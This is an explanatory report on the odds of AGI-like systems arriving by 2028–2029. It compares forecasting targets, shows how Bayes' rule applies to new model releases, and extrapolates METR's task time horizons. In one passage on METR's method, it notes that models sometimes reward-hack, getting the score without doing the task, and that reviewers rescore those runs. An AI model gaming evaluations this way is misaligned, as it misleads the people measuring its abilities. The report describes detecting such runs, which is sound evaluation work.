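# The odds of AGI-like systems within two to three years, and how new model releases should change them

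## What counts as an AGI-like system and what the odds refer to

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Informed forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050.

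That gap comes partly from disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from wording, because the two groups were forecasting different things under different conditions. This report's window starts in December 2026, so two years means the end of 2028 and three years means the end of 2029. A forecast for "before 2028" covers only the first thirteen months.

A frontier model is one at or near the best capability that exists at the time, whether or not its developer has released it. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well, which shapes its later behaviour. An agent is a model that works through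 many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step.

### The targets, roughly from easiest to hardest

The lowest bar in wide use is "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. A user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened the question in January 2020. An earlier wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four feats:

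- passing a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots;
- scoring 90% or more on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve;
- reaching the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
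- learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and exploring all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all of this and be able to explain its reasoning, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. Metaculus chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily.

Metaculus's "first general AI system" is much harder to achieve than the weak version. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of the question, gives the criteria in an older wording. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows images and audio, in which the judges are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. It must average 90% on a question-and-answer set covering many academic fields, with no field below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming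 problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. People casually call the estimates for both versions "the Metaculus AGI date", but in the autumn of 2025 the page of Anthony's question showed October 2027 for the weak version and June 2033 for the strong one.

The next two targets concern work inside AI companies and come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder (AC) milestone as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares AI alone with humans alone. Engineers working with AI might still outperform either, so a company could reach this milestone and sensibly keep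 its whole staff. In the formal version, from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the company can use 5% of its computing supply to run the AI coders.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also have what the group calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Lifland and colleagues put this at roughly the point where a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The formal test from 2025 differs slightly, comparing the AI with the company's own research staff as if every member were as good as its top researcher. The AI may use 1% of the company's compute for this and must also qualify as an automated coder.

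Neither milestone includes law, medicine or accountancy. A forecast of SAR is therefore a forecast of AGI only if we also assume that automated AI research would soon produce AI that is good at everything else. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, expects this step to be quick. The AI Futures Project was less sure in 2025. Its simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalled until more compute arrived, and it described its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Someone could consistently give SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and AGI a much lower chance by the end of 2028.

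The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI tests for general ability directly. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. The definition is demanding because it covers every such occupation, so a system that excelled in all but a handful would fail.

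Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) must be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues use this definition for AGI in their tables. As a thought experiment, the AI Futures Project imagines putting the system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system should then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

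The broadest target is high-level machine intelligence, from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The 69-year gap is odd because an occupation is made of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap is better evidence of how respondents interpret a question than of what machines will do.

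The plain definition at the head of this section is less demanding than the last three of these. An AI that did most desk work as well as a competent professional would match skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, but it would still fall short of the 90th percentile and of the top experts. It should be more likely than TED-AI by any given date, though few forecasters publish odds for it.

A single system could meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose that in mid-2028 a company has a model, which it runs only on its own servers, that writes all the company's code, picks experiments as well as its best scientist and does the work of a strong professional in nearly every office job. The model would qualify as an automated coder and, on the 2025 test, as a superhuman AI researcher. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because nobody can buy it, and would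 still fail if the company sold it at six times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's stronger question would stay open until someone connected the model to a robot and it built the Ferrari that the question requires. The model could also fail the two-hour Turing test if its developer had trained it never to pose as a human. Whether it counted as TED-AI would depend on how far a strong professional is from a top expert in thousands of jobs, which no one has measured.

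Benchmark scores cannot settle whether a system is AGI either. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that ordinary people can solve and that AI systems long found hard. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the third edition in September 2026, the foundation said that it was not claiming the model was AGI. The model got that score in a test set-up with features that OpenAI had designed, and it did much worse in the foundation's standard set-up. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. By that standard, even a perfect score in any set-up would not be enough, because people might still be able to devise other such tasks.

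Some well-known predictions don't specify a test for AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, reports that in January 2025 the leaders of AI companies gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026, and it lists the unclear definition as a weakness. Without a test, nobody can say which event would have counted, even though 2026 is nearly over.

### Median dates and probabilities

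Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median alone doesn't show how likely a much earlier date is, though readers often treat it as the expected date of arrival and assume that chance is small. The invented figures below illustrate this with two forecasts that both have a median at the end of 2032.

| By the end of | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
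|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | under 1% |
| 2028 | 18% | 2% |
| 2029 | 29% | 7% |
| 2030 | 38% | 17% |
| 2031 | 45% | 32% |
| 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| 2035 | 62% | 90% |
| 2040 | 75% | 99% |

Under the wide forecast, AGI has a 29% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, about four times its chance under the narrow one. The chance that it arrives in a given year is the difference between that year's row and the row before. In the wide forecast, this chance peaks in 2029 at 11 percentage points, three years before the median. The median is later than the peak because half of the probability is either spread thinly over the decades after 2032 or assigned to AGI never arriving.

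Real forecasts tend to look like the wide column. In the autumn of 2025, the Metaculus crowd's median for the first general AI system was June 2033, but it gave a 25% chance by October 2028, as Anthony's page shows. A straight line between those two points gives about 31% by the end of 2029. Eli Lifland's own timeline, in the AI Futures Project's post of December 2025, gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance five years later, by mid-2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085, more than fifty years after that.

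A forecaster's median date for AGI can move a long way with little change in the near-term odds, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a forecaster who decides that AGI will take until 2060 if present methods fail may push their median back by years without changing their probability of AGI by 2029.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many published forecasts are conditional, meaning that they give the probability of an event assuming something else does or does not happen. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The overall probability must also include the cases where that assumption fails. Suppose that SAR by some date has a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 15% chance if companies or governments do, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 ×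 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 47%. Quoting the 60% as the overall probability would overstate it by about 13 points.

This correction now matters in practice because companies and governments are openly discussing a slower pace. Two people who agree about the technology can also publish different odds if one reports the conditional number and the other includes a view about politics.

The expert date of 2050 is also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. A median date implies a 50% chance by that year, so the overall chance by 2050 is 80% times 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, assuming a straight line between the panel's conditional median and its 75% mark in 2065. These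 estimates are rough because the two medians may come from different people.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw, in which people ask what is likely if a policy happens when they want to know what the policy would do. For example, companies are most likely to slow down when their unreleased models alarm them, so slowdowns would occur disproportionately when AGI was already close. A forecaster might therefore give AGI a fairly high chance if there is a slowdown, even while believing that slowing down delays it by years.

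### In the laboratory, on sale, in the economy

A capability can exist inside a company well before outsiders can use it, and longer still before it changes how most people work. The targets refer to different points in this process. AC, SAR and TED-AI arrive when a system with the ability exists, even if only its developer knows. Metaculus uses the day someone publicly describes the system, and under its older wording either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developer is enough. The Forecasting Research Institute waits until the system is on sale below its cost ceiling and a majority of the panel agrees that it qualifies, which adds the time experts need to change their minds.

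Economic definitions would be met later still. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which the AI Futures Project summarises, was for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project has also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue to the point where it makes up most of the world economy, but concedes that nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI.

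Mowshowitz, in thezvi, adds another endpoint, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. It could come before any of this, and if automated research moved fast enough, it could pass while employment statistics still looked ordinary. A system could also pass the TED-AI test before employment changed much, because the test requires only that the system could do any 10% of American remote jobs on half of the country's AI computing capacity. If output grew in proportion to compute, a system that just met this standard could do about a fifth of remote work using every suitable chip in the country. Doing the rest would require more chips or models that need less compute.

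## How a model release should change a probability

A forecaster who has fixed a target and a date still has to decide how far each new model should move the odds. Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, or one chance that the event happens for every three that it doesn't. The rule is:

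new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2029, and a company then releases a model that was twice as likely to appear if AGI is coming by that date as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 40%. If the model was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%, however impressive the model is.

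Most releases should change the probability very little. Anyone who expects steady progress already expects the next model to beat the last one, so their forecast includes that improvement. It should change only to the extent that the release differs from what they expected.

Two people can therefore react very differently to the same news. In November 2026 METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had already made the major ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) He added that anyone making a major update must have got an earlier estimate wrong, which is too strict as a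 general rule. Events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the forecaster may have to make a major update when one does.

The same observation can also have a different likelihood ratio for each hypothesis. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. One reason was that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

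### Conservation of expected evidence

Before a release, a forecaster can list the possible outcomes and the probability they would hold after each. The average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the probability they hold today. With two possible outcomes, a strong release and a weak one, this means:

P(AGI) = P(AGI | strong) × P(strong) + P(AGI | weak) × P(weak)

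Suppose the forecaster starts at 30%, thinks the next release has an 80% chance of being strong, and would raise the forecast to 33% if it is. A weak release must then lower the forecast to 18%, because 0.8 × 33% + 0.2 × 18% = 30%. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that this principle applies to the size of updates as well as their direction, so a likely small move one way has to balance an unlikely large move the other way.

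If a strong release would raise the odds of AGI, a weak one must lower them. Forecasters can easily break this rule without noticing. For example, someone might treat a strong release as proof of rapid progress and a weak one as proof that the company is holding back a better model. Their forecast would rise either way, and if they can see that in advance, they should raise it now.

Companies hold some models back, so a weak public release may be only slight evidence that AGI isn't near. Suppose developers keep nearly all their best models private, so that a strong public release has a 10% chance if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it isn't. A strong release then multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 10, while a weak one lowers them slightly, multiplying them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.

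One safeguard is to write down the update before the evidence arrives. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this in April 2026 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported a staff productivity gain of about 4x from its Mythos Preview model, without making clear what the figure meant. Read literally, it meant that AI help was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast without it. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and put the gain at about 1.55x. But he wrote that if he came to believe the 4x figure, his median for the automated coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years. He also guessed that some people at Anthropic would push their dates back if the true gain proved much lower than they thought.

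### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster follows a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and considers three hypotheses about how fast it is rising.

| Rise in the index per year | Probability of the hypothesis | Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 if it is true | Expected gain in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 30% | 5% | 2.7 points |
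| 15 points | 50% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| 28 points | 20% | 65% | 9.3 points |

The overall chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% + 0.2 × 65%, or 27%. Nearly half of that comes from the fastest hypothesis, although the forecaster gives it only a 20% chance of being true.

Four months later, a new frontier model scores 2 points above the previous best. All three hypotheses predicted a larger gain, but a single release can miss the underlying trend, for example because the company wanted a cheaper model or released it early, or because the index measured it badly. Suppose these deviations from the trend follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that about two-thirds of releases land within 3 points of the trend. The likelihood of the result under each hypothesis is then proportional to exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between the actual and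 expected gain and s is the standard deviation.

This gives 0.98, 0.61 and 0.05 for the slow, middle and fast hypotheses. If we multiply each by its starting probability and rescale so that the three add up to 100%, we get 48%, 50% and 2%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls from 27% to about 16%.

With noise of 5 points instead of 3, the likelihoods are 0.99, 0.84 and 0.34, and the probabilities of the hypotheses become 38%, 53% and 9%. The forecast falls only to about 21%. The same release now favours the slow hypothesis over the fast one by about 3 to 1, compared with about 19 to 1 under the smaller noise. Two forecasters who disagree only about how erratic releases are could therefore end up with forecasts 5 percentage points apart.

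Other results would have moved the forecast as follows.

| Gain after four months | Forecast with noise of 3 points | Forecast with noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% | 21% |
| 4 points | 20% | 24% |
| 6 points | 26% | 27% |
| 8 points | 36% | 31% |
| 10 points | 47% | 35% |

The forecaster expected a gain of 5.2 points on average. A release with exactly that gain lowers the forecast slightly from 27%, to 23% with the smaller noise and 25% with the larger. This is because a typical result is weak evidence against both very slow and very fast progress, and much of the AGI probability came from very fast progress. With noise of 3 points, the forecast stays at 27% only if the gain is about 6 points. The chance of a smaller gain is roughly 60%, so the next release is more likely to lower the forecast than to raise it. The rises are larger than the falls on average, so the average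 forecast after the release is still 27%.

The forecaster has to choose the noise level before seeing the result, ideally from how widely past releases have scattered around their trend. Someone who blames noise for every disappointment but takes every success at face value would lower the probability to 21% after a gain of 2 points and raise it to 47% after a gain of 10. This breaks the conservation rule, as does the reasoning about hidden models.

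A forecaster can learn much more from several releases than from one. If the index continued at the same slow pace and gained only 6 points in a full year, the forecast would fall to about 10% even with noise of 5 points. The gains predicted by the slow and fast hypotheses differ by 20 points after a year, but by less than 7 after four months.

### Correlated benchmarks

Developers usually announce a model with a long table of benchmark scores. These scores are rarely independent evidence, because the same training and design choices affect all of them. Multiplying three likelihood ratios of 3 to get a combined ratio of 27 is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent.

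In the worked example, suppose the noise is 5 points and three benchmarks give disappointing results that all reflect the same underlying shortfall. A forecaster who counts them as three independent results lowers the forecast to about 16%, when it should still be about 21%. This mistake has nearly the same effect as assuming noise of 3 points, and it makes the forecaster much too confident.

Benchmarks can also share a bias. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam points out that test designers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones common in real jobs. A company that trains its models heavily on such tasks could raise a dozen scores at once while the models improve much less at ordinary work. After the first score, the others would then add very little evidence. A different kind of evidence, such as records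 of how much work employees hand over to a model, would add more.

Forecasters' opinions are correlated too. When several of them shorten their timelines after reading the same METR report, their agreement is some evidence about how to interpret the report, but the report still counts only once.

### Updating on mood

People's reaction to a model is weaker evidence than its results, and it often depends on what they had hoped for. If a model disappoints people after a year of hype, a careful forecaster may have no reason to change their estimate. The reaction is informative only if it would have been different had AGI been nearer or further away, and only to the extent that it adds information beyond the model's scores and people's experience of using it.

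After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). One reader commented that many people had lengthened their timelines because the model was an incremental step, but that market sentiment had shortened the reader's own. The reader argued that a modest release would encourage rivals to spend more on catching up, which could well be true, and accepted that a runaway winner would attract less money. But the reader also said that the prize of leading in AGI would outweigh everything else even if technology stocks fell, bubbles burst and benchmarks stagnated. It is hard to see why better market sentiment should shorten the reader's timeline if none of those events would lengthen it.

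### Time passing without AGI

The probability of AGI by a fixed date also falls as time passes without AGI, if nothing else is learned. The forecaster removes the probability assigned to dates that have passed and rescales the rest. The wide forecast in the previous section gave AGI an 8% chance by the end of 2027 and 29% by the end of 2029. If 2027 ends without AGI, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance by the end of 2029 becomes (29 − 8)/(100 − 8), or about 23%. If 2028 also ends without it, the chance drops to about 13%.

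The chance of AGI within "the next three years" can rise while the chance of AGI by a fixed date falls, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Under the same wide forecast, the chance of AGI within three years is 29% at the end of 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, the three years run to the end of 2030 and the chance is (38 − 8)/92, or about 33%. Comparing forecasts made at different times therefore requires calendar dates.

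The passage of time also provides evidence about which forecaster is right, though the evidence is often weak. Suppose Lifland and colleagues give a 50% chance, the middle of their range, to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, and a sceptic gives 5%. If 2028 begins without such a system, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 95% chance and Lifland and colleagues 50%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 in the sceptic's favour. Someone who had trusted both equally would then put about 66% on the sceptic being right. If such a system arrives before 2028, the ratio will be 10 to 1 in favour of Lifland and colleagues.

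Earlier milestones can test a forecast well before its deadline, because missing one is evidence against the forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) examined Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. In a post announcing the piece, Greenblatt (2025) said he had laid out a timeline leading to that outcome so that people could update before it was too late. He expected events to have clearly falsified the prediction by the middle of 2027. By early 2027, he instead expected systems that might make research engineering at AI companies about twice as fast and could complete a full day's work for a skilled engineer more often than not.

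### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Greenblatt's response to GPT-5 is a useful real example because he gave his probabilities before and after the release, with his reasons. He was forecasting AI that could fully automate AI research and development, which is narrower than AGI. At the start of 2025 he gave it about a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033.

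He had also thought that progress in 2025 might be very fast. He mainly measured it by METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. He had considered it plausible that companies would reach an 8-hour horizon at 50% success by August, by greatly expanding reinforcement learning and getting very large training runs to work well. In that scenario, models would also have come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and scored perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

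That did not happen. In 2025, up to August, the horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Greenblatt described this as perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but noted that the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by progress closer to the old pace. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and his probability of it by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

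Greenblatt moved towards later dates after a period of faster-than-usual progress. This makes sense because he had given real weight to even faster progress. A forecaster who had expected the historical 210 days could have moved towards earlier dates on the same figures.

He thought there was about a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, since the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average and he expected it to double about every 170. Automating all research engineering would then probably take substantially more than another year, with a median of around two years. Automating the rest of AI research might take a further three months to a year and a half. He expected both later stages to be shorter if models reached the first milestone early, but together they made full automation before 2029 seem unlikely. He now thought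 most paths to full automation before 2028 would need a large breakthrough.

The fall from 25% to 15% divides the odds by about 1.9. He was in effect treating the evidence of those eight months as about twice as likely if full automation would miss the 2029 date as if it would meet it. That is a moderate update, and his forecast for 2033 moved much less, because half of the 10 points he took from the period before 2029 went to the four years after it. Steady progress in 2025 pointed the other way, since it made an early plateau less likely and gave him more confidence in extending the trend, but he judged that this did not outweigh the missing acceleration.

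A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether Greenblatt was over-updating on a single model, GPT-5. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors while it developed better ones. If so, GPT-5 was a noisy measure of what the company could do and deserved less weight. The objection has some force, but Greenblatt was also relying on the whole year's trend. Another commenter criticized how many people were relying on METR's horizon, which was only one set of data.

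Eight months later he reversed most of the change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE means software engineering, he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, effectively the same deadline, from about 15% to perhaps 26%. That roughly doubled the odds and returned him to his estimate from the start of 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done much better than he expected. He didn't consider this much of an update by itself, since some models will always be larger jumps than others, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He now put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, much closer to the 96 days that had seemed too fast in August.

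He also said he had underestimated models' time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, and they now appeared to be about 20 times as long. The measure he had relied on in August missed the area where models were improving fastest, much as the commenter had warned. Some of the new evidence still supported later dates, because the models' judgement remained poor in many areas and was improving more slowly than their other abilities. Greenblatt called his numbers unstable and said he had shifted moderately towards longer timelines in the previous week just from thinking more.

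He was also careful not to double count. His forecast already assumed that progress would speed up as full automation came closer, because more useful AI speeds up AI research. This speedup should shorten the timeline further only if there were signs that it was happening earlier or more strongly than he had assumed.

METR's November estimate appears to be such a sign. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic's overall acceleration was about 2 times, probably mostly due to AI, and even the low figure it said would be unsurprising was 1.3. By Bayes' rule, this should raise a forecast like Greenblatt's again. How much is less clear, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which overlap with the kind of work on which he had already come to expect rapid progress.

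## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

Greenblatt, like many other forecasters, built his forecasts around METR's time horizon because it measures AI ability in hours of human work. If a model's horizon is 16 hours, a forecaster can compare that with the length of programmers' projects and count the doublings between the two. A benchmark score of 70% gives little idea of how much better a model must get before it can do a programmer's job.

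### How METR measures a time horizon

METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks took people from one second to 16 hours. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

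METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person raises less than they would an ordinary average. When it has no reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

The model then attempts every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the number at about eight attempts per task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now puts it at six. The model works inside a harness, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Reviewers look for runs with reward hacking, where the model gets the score without doing the task, and rescore them.

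Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log2(H / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

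For example, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. If we treat the 16 hours as exact, b is about 0.59. The curve then gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task, 32% on a 40-hour task and 2% on a 2,000-hour task. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about four minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

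Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours. Its odds of success also differ between tasks of similar length, so it won't have an even chance on every 16-hour task. GPT-5's horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

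### The record since GPT-4

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the interval for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
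|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
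| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The estimated doubling time depends on which models are included in the trend. It is about seven months for the whole period since 2019, with METR's January fit giving 196 days and another fit giving 207. It falls to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year at 207 days, 6.9 at 131 days and 17 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January release, estimates growth of about 10x a year, which is a doubling every 110 days.

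METR published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

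These figures are third-hand, and a time horizon measured on new tasks isn't directly comparable with earlier ones measured on old tasks. Still, the figures fit the earlier record. Growth from 16 hours in March to 40 hours in early September would be a doubling every 4.2 months. In the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least 8.1 times, or once every 4.4 months or faster.

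A doubling time of about four months therefore looks like the best estimate. The 207-day figure depends heavily on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could do only tasks lasting seconds, and progress has been faster than that for more than three years. The 89-day figure comes from a few models over a short period. Growth could still slow, for example if companies can't keep expanding compute as quickly. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and companies could no longer scale it as fast. The November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

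### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then:

time to target = doubling time × log2(target / present value)

A working year is about 2,000 hours. To reach that length from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 125, or 7.0 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months, until July 2028. The 80% horizon starts at 3.1 hours and needs 9.3 doublings, which takes until April 2029. The table gives the dates for other targets and doubling times, all starting from mid-March 2026.

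| Doubling time | One month (167 hours) at 50% | One year (2,000 hours) at 50% | Three years (6,000 hours) at 50% | One year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | January 2029 | April 2029 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | February 2030 | January 2031 | June 2031 |

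METR's original paper projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Even the slowest projection in the table now reaches that horizon several months before that range begins, because the starting point is much higher.

The forecast depends more on the trend we choose than on the starting model. If we start instead from GPT-6 Astra at 40 hours in September 2026 and use the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the year-long horizon arrives in May 2028. If the doubling time returned to 207 days after September 2026, the year-long horizon would arrive in November 2029.

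### How much the measurements could be wrong

The forecast date is not very sensitive to errors in the starting horizon, because it depends on the horizon's logarithm. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the target is one doubling closer, or four months at the current pace. A tenfold error moves the date by only 13 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every remaining doubling.

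The starting horizon is uncertain. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31. According to Metavert, only 5 tasks took 16 hours or more, so METR had very few tasks hard enough to show the limit of Mythos Preview's ability. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, or 2.7 doublings, so any date in the table shifts by about 11 months from one end of the interval to the other.

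Critics also object to METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. The people METR hires are mostly graduates of leading universities, with about five years' relevant experience on average. If they're faster than typical engineers by the same factor on every task, all the horizons are too short by that factor and the doubling time is unaffected.

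*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at the current pace. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, which makes a task that many people fail look shorter than it is. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and a 10% change would move the July 2028 date by about three months.

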